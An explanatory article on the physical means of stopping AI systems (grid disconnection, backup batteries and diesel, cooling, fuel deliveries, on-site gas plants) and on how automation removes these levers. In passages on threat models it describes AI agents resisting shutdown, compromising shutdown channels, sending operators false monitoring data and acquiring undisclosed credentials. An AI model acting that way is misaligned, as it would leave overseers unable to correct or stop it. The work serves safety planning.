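# Physical Means of Stopping AI Systems, and What Automation Does to Them

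## What is a physical lever of control, and how can automation remove it?

A physical lever of control is a way to stop or limit an AI system by acting on its power, hardware, network links, supplies or workforce rather than its software. Most large AI models run in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips that need electricity, cooling, network connections and repair. For now, people provide all of these, so they can withhold them.

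That fact is why people often respond to worries about AI by saying that we can always unplug it. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Oly Sourbut, who writes about AI risk, recounts a visit in which officials at the British Foreign Office gave a version of this reply. The reply is correct in many settings. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that an operator can disconnect a model that runs on known infrastructure, revoke its permissions or shut down its hardware. But they point out that the reply assumes people will recognize the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can stop it without creating a greater hazard.

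How far those assumptions hold depends on scale. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Peter Hall interviewed Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation. Vermeer said a cutoff at a single site is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Doing the same worldwide, he said, would be "an almost impossible thing to do." He thought local measures would be enough for the incidents that had happened by then.

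People would want such measures most after a loss of control, when human oversight no longer constrains an AI system, but even then they would try other things first. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) places disconnection from the electricity grid last in a series of escalating responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

### The main levers

| Lever | What people do | Who holds it |
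|---|---|---|
| Power on site | Switch off the servers' supply, including batteries and generators | Data center staff |
| Grid connection | Open the switch between the site and the public grid | Utility or grid operator |
| Network links | Unplug or block the site's data connections | Data center, telecom companies |
| Chips | Switch off, remove or refuse to authorize particular processors | Owner or cloud company; possibly the manufacturer |
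| Fuel and spare parts | Stop deliveries | Suppliers, haulers, customs |
| Human labor | Refuse to operate or repair the equipment | Technicians, operators, drivers |
| Running infrastructure by hand | Keep water, power or transport going without the automatic controls | Field crews |

Manual fallback, the last of these, keeps the water running while the automatic system is off. It stops nothing by itself, but it often determines whether people can tolerate the consequences of using any of the other levers. Labor is also unusual because workers can use it without getting to the machine. They only have to stay away, although this may take a while to have any effect.

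Lawmakers have mostly not regulated the physical levers. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own. No legal instrument in force covers three of them: the servers, the computing hardware and the power supply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in the summer of 2026, would not cover them either. Its four measures are stopping the model from producing output, ending access to it, suspending a particular pattern of use, and shutting the system down. None of these applies to the hardware or the power supply.

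One reason may be that physical stops are blunt. If someone shuts down a server, someone else can start the program on another. A power cut can corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it does not undo what the system has already done in the outside world.

### Six conditions

Suppose an elevator in an office tower will not stop, and someone wants to halt it by cutting the electricity in the basement. They have to know which panel feeds the elevator and be able to reach it, probably through a locked door. They have to be the building manager or someone else with the right to cut the power. Somebody has to know which breaker to open and how to free passengers from a car that halts between floors. The building must have no emergency generator that would restart the elevator. And the tenants have to put up with the consequences, which range from a nuisance on the third floor to a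 serious problem on the fortieth, and are worse if the same breaker feeds the lights.

Any physical lever has to meet the same six conditions:

1. people can find the hardware;
2. they can reach it;
3. someone has the authority to act;
4. skilled people are available;
5. the target has no substitute supply;
6. the cost is bearable.

A physical lever stops working if any one of the conditions it depends on fails. For example, a manager with the key, the authority and a good electrician still cannot stop an elevator by cutting the building's power if a generator keeps it running.

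According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems that stay inside data centers is fairly straightforward, but finding the hardware a rogue system runs on could be very difficult or effectively impossible. If the search fails, the remaining options are to shut down parts of the power grid, disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or use pervasive cyber weapons, and it is unclear whether any of these would work.

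*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how states could prove to each other that they had stopped a large training run. To show that a data center is off, a state must disconnect it from its backup power supply as well as its main one. Unplugging the whole building also cuts off everyone else whose computing runs there, so the paper recommends keeping AI chips away from other important machines. A state could instead unplug only certain chips or servers and let outsiders check with cameras or inspections. This disrupts other users less but is harder to check.

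Sienicki and Sienicki arrive at a similar set of factors, but they include observability, the ability to see that something consequential is happening, whereas the six conditions apply only once someone has noticed and wants to act. They also observe that redundancy can both help and hinder a shutdown, because spare capacity keeps essential services running, but extra copies of the dangerous system keep that system running too.

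### How automation takes a lever away

Automation can remove a lever of control by removing the people who held it. Elevators once had attendants who drove them, and the attendants could stop a city's elevators by going on strike. Push-button controls ended that power without any ban on strikes. In lights-out operation, a factory runs for long periods with no people on site, so there are no workers to walk out and nobody near the machines to press a stop button.

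Automation can also move the control to a remote computer. An operator still opens a physical valve or breaker, but from a screen in another town. The command passes through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The lever then works only while those computers carry out the operator's commands and report accurate data. This matters a good deal if the system to be stopped is good at breaking into computers. Colgan and colleagues describe an AI agent that compromises the systems that would carry a shutdown order, or sends its operators false monitoring data so that nobody concludes anything is wrong.

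Automation can also leave the hardware, staff and legal authority in place but make using them more disruptive. If a hospital, a bank and a port all come to run on an AI service, pulling the cable is just as easy as before but much harder to justify. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organization may keep its legal authority and physical access yet find it steadily harder to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. Vermeer goes further and says that incentives already discourage using a kill switch, even in a simple case where building one is trivial.

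In practice these losses tend to occur together. A water company that automates its pumps first cuts the night shift, then moves the controls to a central office, and some years later finds that nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand. Switching off the automatic system then leaves customers without water, though nobody decided to make shutdown more disruptive.

Automation can also create new levers. Stopping forty pumping stations took forty crews when each station had its own, but one person in a remote control room can stop them all in a minute. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data center chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. Such levers are much better at reaching the target and need far fewer people, but anyone who gets into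 the control room or learns to forge the message can use them too. Because a given piece of automation can strengthen one condition and ruin another, it is worth checking all six before calling the change a loss or a gain.

### Why some systems become hard to unplug

Sourbut's answer to the Foreign Office covers what makes any system hard to switch off, not just automation. It leaves aside whether an AI system would have a motive to resist shutdown, which a separate technical literature discusses. Sourbut half-seriously calls the difficulty of switching a system off "un-unpluggability" and identifies six sources of it.

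Rapidity means that a system gains power or does damage faster than people can react, even if they have full access to the switch. Imperceptibility means that people do not notice the system gaining power, or do not see that the effects are harmful, until it is too late. Early warning can make up for slow reactions, and vice versa. Sourbut suggests little against rapidity besides anticipation and cautious building, and thinks faster shutdown mechanisms for data centers might help a little.

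A more mundane obstacle is robustness. Software engineers avoid single points of failure and plan for some of their machines losing power, whether by accident or on purpose. To stop a service built this way, someone has to find and disable many separate parts of it. Sourbut does not know how to mitigate this, and it is hard to see how anyone could while customers pay for services that never go down.

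Once an AI system becomes foundational, removing it damages things people value, which gives them a reason to oppose its removal. The claim that "we can always unplug it" therefore raises the question of who "we" are. Sourbut expected the earliest practical difficulties to come from this kind of dependence, and as much from emotional attachment to AI companions as from economic need.

Defence covers weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection, which a system or its owners can hold in reserve as a deterrent. Expansionism is the capacity to copy and spread. The usual way to stop something that spreads is to remove the resources it spreads into, but software copies easily and the computing resources available to it are very large. Sourbut thought that licensing and monitoring computing power would probably come too late once a self-copying system was loose.

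Enough of any one of the six properties can make a system hard to stop. The list is useful for thinking about physical levers because Sourbut also considers who has an incentive to bring about each property. Developers competing for customers want their products to be robust, fast and indispensable, so those three properties should appear through ordinary business, even if no AI misbehaves. A system would have more reason to develop imperceptibility, defence and expansionism for itself, and Sourbut expected these to come later. Some early signs have since appeared. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents under test have acquired and used credentials and accounts that their operators did not know about.

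### Gradual disempowerment and the threshold for a takeover

People can also lose their levers long before they want to use them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence through growing reliance on AI, without any single act of seizure. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need human labor. A government that depends on clerks, taxpayers and soldiers has to take some account of them, because workers can strike and security forces can refuse orders. Nobody designed this power to refuse as a safeguard, and it disappears as AI takes over the work, without anyone having to abolish it.

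Kulveit and colleagues contrast this drift with an abrupt takeover. For physical levers, though, it matters more that the drift could make a takeover easier. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve, can take over only if it gets past the means people have of stopping it. Where technicians come in every day to replace failed parts, it would have to deceive them, coerce them or find substitutes for them. Where machines already do the repairs, that obstacle is gone, and a less capable system could succeed, even if it had nothing to do with the automation.

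How much lower is uncertain, because one working lever may be enough, even though each lever needs all six conditions to hold. For example, a system confined to a single known site with no other source of power stops when the site loses power, whatever has happened to the workforce. Losing levers may therefore make little difference at first, but a large one when the last working lever is lost.

The underlying idea has critics. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes, argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, which is bad but different. It reasons that humans would still own the capital, and that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and would have every reason to coordinate against their own removal. The essay rates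 scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That last argument seems the weakest when applied to levers, since people need some means of acting to respond, and the process gradually removes those means. The essay concedes that if nobody solves alignment, competition pushes people towards relying on misaligned systems. That is the case in which a lower threshold would matter.

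*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The assumption does look doubtful for supplies, because chips, fuel and spare parts come through long supply chains that a society with failing institutions might not maintain.

### The parts of a power grid

Electricity, the lever that "unplug it" brings to mind, is delivered through a grid. Power plants generate it, and transformers raise its voltage so that transmission lines can carry it over long distances. At substations, other transformers lower the voltage for the distribution lines that serve homes and most businesses. Circuit breakers are heavy switches that open automatically when they detect a fault, or when an operator sends a command. The utility is the company that delivers the power, and its meter marks where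 its side ends and the customer's begins. A grid operator, sometimes a separate body, keeps supply and demand in balance from second to second. An imbalance makes the grid's frequency drift from its normal 60 cycles per second in North America or 50 in Europe, and if it drifts too far, equipment disconnects to prevent damage.

A big data center is a customer on the public grid, often with its own substation. The industry calls a single customer that draws very large amounts of power a large load, and a Texas law sets the threshold at 75 megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts). Curtailment is an order or agreement by which a customer cuts its use of grid power. Curtailment does not necessarily turn anything off, because most of these sites have backup power from batteries and generators. Some also have behind-the-meter generation, meaning they produce power on their own property that never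 passes through the utility's meter. An off-grid site has no connection to the public grid, so no utility can disconnect it.

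## What happens when a data center loses its power supply?

When a utility opens the breaker connecting a data center to the grid, the computers normally keep running. Batteries take over within milliseconds, diesel generators replace them a minute or so later, and the site keeps operating until its fuel runs out or part of the backup system breaks. Whether cutting grid power stops an AI system therefore depends on the equipment between the substation and the servers.

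### From the substation to the servers

Cables carry power from a large site's substation through a series of breakers to a transfer switch, which can draw on either the grid or the site's own generators. If the grid supply fails, the generators start, and the switch connects the building to them once they are up to speed. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which comes after the switch, provides power until then. Panels then divide the power among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Many sites build this chain twice, as an A feed and a B feed, so that a server can run on either.

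The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the US and Canadian grids, describes several kinds of UPS in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025). Some data centers have large central units, each serving 2 to 5 megawatts from a bank of batteries. Others put a small unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in each rack. A third design replaces the batteries with a heavy flywheel, whose momentum generates electricity for the few seconds it takes a clutch to connect a diesel engine.

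Batteries typically hold enough energy to run a data center at full load for several minutes. According to NERC, in a full grid outage they only need to last until a generator starts. They also keep servers running through disturbances too short for people to notice at home. For example, a short circuit on a transmission line can pull the voltage down for a twentieth of a second, which is enough to crash a server.

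### The first minutes and hours

The handover from batteries to generators sometimes fails. On March 29, 2025, a Google data center zone in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power and its batteries failed before the generators could take over. TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* put the disruption at six hours and ten minutes. The failed UPS probably also kept the generators' power from reaching the servers, and technicians had to bypass it, as Techzine's *Emergency systems cause Google Cloud outage* explained. (Techzine also put normal battery life at a few hours, which does not fit NERC's account.)

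Google Cloud (2026) reported that in October 2026 a fault in a controller, a small industrial computer, kept the generators at a Google site in London from taking the load, and the batteries carried the building until they were empty. Generators can also start properly and then stop. Google Cloud (2020) traced a June 2020 power loss on the US East Coast to a problem with the generators' fuel supply, which on-site staff had to work around before they could restart the generators.

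These cases are public because something went wrong. Companies have little reason to write up outages in which everything worked, so the reports are a poor guide to how often backup power fails. Someone cutting the power to stop an AI system might be helped by a faulty backup battery, but could not count on it.

Cooling is a less obvious limit than electricity, and in some ways a tighter one. Servers turn nearly all the power they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and fans have to remove. This equipment also needs backup power, and it does not always restart by itself.

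Backup systems can fail when a data center loses grid power. On July 15, 2026, Pacific time, the grid voltage at a site Google uses in the Netherlands dropped for three milliseconds, according to Google Cloud (2026), and breakers tripped on both feeds. The flywheel generator on the B feed took over without a gap, but the one on the A feed failed. Two of the three affected rows of racks moved to the B feed, and the third overloaded a breaker and lost power. The chillers and most of the hall still had electricity. But the chiller controller had gone offline, so the pumps that circulate chilled water stopped and did not restart, and construction work had put the second cooling system out of use.

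Some storage machines overheated and shut themselves down about an hour after the fault. After two hours the hall reached 44°C (111°F), above the safe operating limit, and Google's engineers then shut down every machine they could still reach. Cooling came back only after staff switched the pumps from automatic to manual control, nearly five hours after a voltage dip too brief to see.

That hall held ordinary cloud servers and storage. A single rack of current AI chips can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat, so an AI hall that lost its cooling would probably reach its temperature limit in minutes, and the chips would slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage. Stopping the pumps would therefore halt an AI system much sooner than waiting for the fuel to run out, but it would put expensive hardware at risk and require access to the pumps or their controls.

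### Days on diesel

Once the generators are running and the cooling works, the limit is fuel. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons for each kilowatt-hour it produces, which means that it turns about 35 percent of the energy in the fuel into electricity. A site drawing 1 gigawatt, the scale of the largest AI campuses, uses a million kilowatt-hours every hour. On diesel alone it would burn:

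- 70,000 gallons an hour;
- 1.68 million gallons a day, enough to fill two and a half Olympic swimming pools.

Data centers commonly keep enough fuel on site for a day or two at full load. Two days' worth for this site would be about 3.4 million gallons. A road tanker carries around 9,000 gallons, so after that the site would need about 187 deliveries a day, or one every eight minutes around the clock. Few suppliers could manage this even if everyone cooperated, and a government could stop the deliveries by closing the road to the gate. Not every AI campus would buy generators for its whole load, since a company can pause a training run and resume it later. Some are building permanent power plants on site, and closing the road would not stop gas that arrives by pipeline.

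The two-day figure assumes that the site keeps everything switched on. If the operators shut down nine tenths of the servers, the same fuel would last about 20 days. One megawatt would power several racks of AI chips, enough to run at least one copy of a large model, and would take only 70 gallons of diesel an hour. At that rate, 3.4 million gallons would last more than five years. The real figure would be much lower, because diesel goes stale and each tank usually serves its own generators, so staff would have to pump fuel between tanks. Still, somebody inside could probably keep a small part of the system running for months. Cutting grid power and stopping fuel deliveries would end large-scale computing at the site within days, but people would have to go in to switch off the last few racks.

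Hardly any operators have run on diesel for days. Virginia has about 9,000 generators, some 4,700 of them in Loudoun County, the center of the state's data center industry, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. The state legislature's research staff found that operators want the generators for outages lasting days, but that most sites had no more than two minor outages in two years, nearly all of them between one and five hours long. Engines that have run for only a few hours at a time may well have problems when they run for days.

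Air pollution permits also cap how many hours most of these generators may run. A site that expected a cutoff could not legally add fuel storage quickly either. *Diesel Generators*, an online text hosted by the University of Texas at Arlington, says permits and approvals take two to six weeks across the US, and Texas requires 30 days' notice before anyone builds or modifies a fuel tank. An operator already defying a shutdown order would have little reason to follow these rules.

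### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

On several occasions, large numbers of data centers in northern Virginia have switched to backup power within seconds of each other, although no utility had cut them off.

The first of these events that NERC investigated took place at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024. A lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line and caused a short circuit. The line's breakers opened, as they should. Most short circuits on overhead lines are brief, so breakers are usually set to close again automatically. This one was permanent, so the line short-circuited again each time the breakers closed. There were six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds and pulling the local voltage down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

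Batteries can carry the servers through a dip like that, and the servers return to grid power once the voltage recovers. But many of the data centers also had a control that counts disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, moves the whole site to backup power until a person reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. NERC found that the customers' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected all of it.

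A similar event of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025, and then a much larger one on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 that morning a conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it on another 230,000-volt line. The sleeve had overheated, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly. The sequence that followed comes from the preliminary findings of Dominion Energy, the local utility, in the slides that accompany Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*:

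| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line's breakers opened, closed again and reopened |
| 7:56:25 to 7:56:30 | Breakers at each end tried again and reopened |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 megawatts of data center load left the grid |
| 7:57:25 to 7:57:30 | Breakers made a last attempt and locked open |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 megawatts left |

The timing of the first wave resembles that of 2024, but the engineers had not confirmed the same cause when they presented the findings in August. The second wave had a different trigger. When a lot of load disappears, less power flows through the lines and the voltage rises. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, explained that the first data centers to disconnect pushed the voltage high enough to make the controls at others disconnect too. PJM put the net loss at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the two waves combined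 and the largest such event in its history. That is nearly 4 percent of the power its customers were using at the time, and more than half of the peak load of northern Virginia's two main data center clusters.

The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. Until then they ran on their own generators, but someone looking only at the grid's meters would have thought that almost 4 gigawatts of computing had shut down.

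Grid operators already make use of backup generators. On July 2, 2026, during a heat wave, PJM warned large customers around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia that they might have to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization. PJM never gave the order, which would have relieved the grid while leaving the computers on.

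The 2026 event also suggests how much a deliberate cutoff would disturb other customers. Grid frequency rose from its normal 60 cycles per second to 60.092, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reported that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago, but PJM found no significant effect on reliability. A system that absorbed the sudden loss of 3,800 megawatts of load could very likely absorb the planned disconnection of a single 1-gigawatt site, particularly if the site reduced its load in steps. NERC is concerned that these events will keep growing, and it warns that reconnecting a large load too fast also causes trouble. Since the July event, PJM and NERC have proposed reliability requirements for data centers, which Patel (2026) covers in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

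### The switches inside the building

To stop the servers, someone has to break the circuit between the UPS and the racks or shut down the grid supply, the generators and the batteries together. People can do either from inside the building.

The quickest way to cut the power is an emergency power-off switch, often a red button under a cover near the exit of a computer room. It disconnects the room's equipment, including anything running on the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Its main purpose is fire safety, because a UPS keeps cables live after the grid supply has gone, which is dangerous for firefighters. Not every data center has one. The US National Electrical Code requires it only in computer rooms that use the code's special, more permissive wiring rules. Many operators avoid it by wiring to the ordinary standard, because pressing the button by accident can shut down a whole hall.

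Staff can also open the breakers downstream of the UPS one at a time. This takes longer, and in large installations it is a job for trained electricians, since switching heavy equipment wrongly can cause an explosive electrical arc. Electricians routinely padlock an open breaker or slide it out of its cabinet so that nobody can restore power while they work on the line, which a button may not allow. A remote command cannot close a breaker that has been removed, which is a considerable advantage over an on-screen switch if an AI system might interfere with the controls.

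The company running the model may employ none of these people, because many companies rent space in a building that somebody else runs. In the Dutch outage, Google depended on an outside provider to restore power and cooling. The first on-site technician in Google's timeline for the cloud service arrived more than six hours after the fault, to restart equipment that engineers apparently could not recover remotely. An AI developer that rents space could shut down its own servers by software, but would have to ask the landlord to turn off the generators.

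Firefighters can cut a data center's power without asking the operator. On March 1, 2026, during Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates, objects hit an Amazon data center and started a fire. Amazon said the fire department had cut off both the main supply and the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. More than five hours after the impact, the company was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on, according to its updates in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Google Cloud (2023) reported that a leaking cooling pipe started a fire in a UPS room in Paris in April 2023, leading to an evacuation, a fire department response and a power shutdown.

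So outsiders can switch off an entire site, including its backup power, and the owner may need their consent to restart it. In the Emirates, the fire department had an obvious emergency, clear authority and a cooperative owner. A fire chief would have much weaker grounds for cutting the power if an AI system were behaving dangerously on servers that were working perfectly.

### Why a power cut pauses a model

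If a data center loses every source of power, the AI system stops, but it still exists. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds. A trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. To run the model, servers copy the weights from storage into the memory of the AI chips. That memory goes blank when the power fails, but the drives keep their contents, and the servers can load the weights again when the power returns.

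A power loss erases whatever was only in memory, including conversations in progress, an AI agent's half-finished tasks, and any training since the last checkpoint. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's state that developers save at intervals so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash. Any notes and plans the system had written to a drive would also survive.

Data centers usually restart successfully after losing power, though with some problems. In March 2026 the AI cloud company Nebius lost power to several racks during planned maintenance by its power provider, and more unannounced cuts followed over the next few hours. By the end of the recovery, only a few machines and services had failed to restart cleanly, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026), and the company had those working again about an hour later.

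A power cut is easier to justify because it is reversible. If officials cut the power over a false alarm, the owner would lose some hours or days of service and a little training, but not a model that took months and a great deal of money to build, so officials could act on weaker evidence. But the owner can restart the model as soon as the power is back, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it somewhere else in the meantime. To erase the model, people would have to wipe or destroy every drive that holds a copy, including the backups that companies keep at other sites in case of a fire or a power cut.

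## Does generating power on site put a data center out of reach?

Many AI companies are now building their own power plants, which a utility cannot switch off. Most of these plants burn natural gas that arrives by pipeline, so the gas supplier can usually stop them by closing the pipe. A site with both a plant and a grid connection is harder to stop, because someone has to shut off both.

### Why developers build their own plants

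Developers generate power on site mostly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. When a large customer asks for one, planners study which new lines and transformers the grid would need, and then someone has to build them. In the United States this can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

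Building a power plant usually costs more than connecting to the grid, but delay costs far more than either. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the price of a plant for 1 gigawatt of computing at about $5 billion. It estimates that an AI company can earn $100 billion a year from that gigawatt, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. Michael Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* uses a much lower figure of $10 to $12 billion a year. At that rate the plant would pay for itself in about six months, which is still much shorter than a wait of several years for a grid connection.

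Texas can order large grid customers to cut their use in an emergency, which gives developers another reason to generate power off the grid. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers* attributes interest in off-grid power partly to a desire to reduce this kind of regulatory risk.

### Ways to arrange the supply

Journalists often call any data center with its own power plant "off-grid," but many of these sites have a grid connection or expect to get one. The difference is important to anyone trying to cut the power.

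| Arrangement | Normal supply | Effect of opening the utility's breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge power | On-site plant until the grid connection is ready | None before the connection; afterwards the plant may stay on as backup |
| Grid plus on-site plant | Both | The plant carries some or all of the load |
| Off-grid | On-site plant only | There is no breaker to open |
| Co-location | An existing power station next door | Depends on whether the station can run apart from the grid |

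Thomas (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Amazon plans to use bridge power at a campus in Pecos County, Texas, where permits show 35 gas turbines producing up to 7.65 gigawatts. The campus would start without a connection to the Texas grid, and Amazon says it designed the site to move to grid service later.

When a data center has both on-site generation and a grid connection, the effect of cutting the grid depends on their relative sizes. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center. If it generates 250 megawatts on site and buys the rest, losing the grid takes away three quarters of its power. If it has 1,200 megawatts of its own generation and a small grid connection, it can keep running at full load without the grid.

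The grid operator can keep some control over a data center co-located with a power plant. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 760-megawatt data center in Freestone County and a 1,099-megawatt gas plant. Under both deals of this kind that the state had approved by then, the grid operator can order the plant to send its full output to the public grid. The data center then has 30 minutes to cut its consumption or switch to backup power, so its computers could keep running on diesel.

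### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins blades that drive a generator. The biggest produce around 400 megawatts. Utilities want these too, and manufacturers have sold their production slots into the 2030s, so data center developers often use smaller machines. Some are jet engines adapted for power generation, which produce 30 to 115 megawatts. Others are piston engines, which work much like a truck engine and produce 0.5 to 20 megawatts.

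Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit much less of the pollution that air permits limit. The data center operator Equinix has installed more than 100 megawatts of them over a decade, according to POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026).

A data center that runs on small generators needs many of them. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they can produce over 2 gigawatts to power 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. Someone could switch off a hundred engines and barely affect the computers, but all the engines depend on the same gas supply.

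### How much of it exists

Companies have announced far more on-site generating capacity than they have built. The most quoted counts come from two research firms, BloombergNEF and Cleanview (founded by Thomas). BloombergNEF's figures here come from Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Cleanview's June figures come from Thomas, and its autumn figures from Newsroom America.

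| Count | Operating | Under construction | Planned or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, worldwide, March 2026 | 2 GW | 7.5 GW | about 114 GW |
| Cleanview, US, June 2026 | about 2 GW | about 1 GW | about 90 GW |
| Cleanview, US, autumn 2026 | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW | over 115 GW |
| BloombergNEF, worldwide, November 2026 | not given | not given | 181 GW |

Almost 90 percent of the projects in the March count were in the United States. The construction figures are the least settled. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* in October that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, but the published numbers imply a roughly fourteenfold rise. Cleanview had just started to track every generating unit separately, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

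It is also unclear how many of the announced plants will ever run. Human Progress cites Thomas's estimate that about 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, 115 gigawatts of announced capacity would yield about 35 gigawatts, seven times what was running in the autumn. Holbrook and colleagues count only binding equipment orders and get 75 gigawatts, but buyers sometimes order turbines before they have a site and then resell them.

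These totals include many sites that will also use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported a narrower count in July 2026. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge was tracking 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply, which together had announced about 10.6 gigawatts. Few companies had much on-site power running by then. Of the roughly 2 gigawatts that Thomas found running in June, about 1.5 belonged to Colossus 1 and 2, the data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

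### What has gone wrong so far

Vantage Data Centers' site in Sterling, Virginia, has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility could not connect it for years, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. When the turbines went down on July 16, 2026, the site ran on its diesel generators for almost 24 hours, Williams (2026) reported in *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*. The data center kept operating despite losing its main power supply.

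A project that the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time. Axios attributed this to problems with power and cooling equipment. Such equipment can fail at any data center, so the case is weak evidence against on-site generation.

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is building for OpenAI, shows how much trouble an on-site power plant can run into before it is built. The first design called for two gas turbine plants. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer asked for a permit that capped it at 248.9 tons, just below the 250 tons that trigger a full federal review. State regulators judged a limit so close to the threshold unenforceable in practice. The developer lowered the cap, but after about 7,000 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, it withdrew the applications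 in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells.

Fuel cells need gas too. In July New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for the site. In August the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit proceeding, and in September the court refused to let it resume. The pipeline company has postponed the pipeline's opening from August 2026 to February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May.

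Colossus 1 started out off-grid on mobile turbines but now has a grid connection. In its early months, the power drawn by its AI chips in training jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and swings like that wear out turbine shafts. A data center might want a grid connection because thousands of other machines on a large grid absorb the swings. Without one, xAI had to install 150 megawatts of batteries.

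Critics think such problems will end much of the trend. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that on-site power was "a flimsy way to deploy AI." Holbrook and colleagues, who sell research on this market, answer that data centers with about 3 gigawatts of computing will be running on power generated on site by the end of 2026. They also concede that reliability complaints are becoming more frequent.

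For stopping an AI system, how owners respond to unreliable on-site power matters more than the breakdowns themselves. The average US grid connection works about 99.93 percent of the time, by Holbrook and colleagues' measure, while an investor quoted by Troutman Pepper Locke puts a single power plant at about 90 percent. To close the gap, owners add spare engines, batteries, diesel generators and often a grid connection, and each addition is one more thing to switch off. The local utility can cut the grid connection at Colossus 1, but this will stop the site only if the company has removed its own generators or let them fall out of use. BloombergNEF, concerned about emissions, warns that plants meant to be temporary may stay in service after the grid arrives. Those plants would also keep the site able to run without the utility.

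Some owners rely on the utility alone to power their AI chips. Microsoft, for example, chose a site in Atlanta for its reliable utility supply and left out on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips there. If the utility disconnected that site, the chips would stop almost at once.

### The pipeline valve

A gas plant needs a continuous supply because gas is so bulky. Suppose a site generates 1 gigawatt, and its machines use about 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity:

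- 1 gigawatt for an hour is 1 million kilowatt-hours, which takes 9 billion Btu;
- a cubic foot of natural gas holds about 1,000 Btu, so the plant burns about 9 million cubic feet an hour;
- in a day it burns 216 million cubic feet, which would fill a cube 600 feet on each side.

An actual contract gives almost the same result. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, agreed to supply a campus in Hubbard, Texas, with 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough to run about 750 megawatts of the engines ordered for the site.

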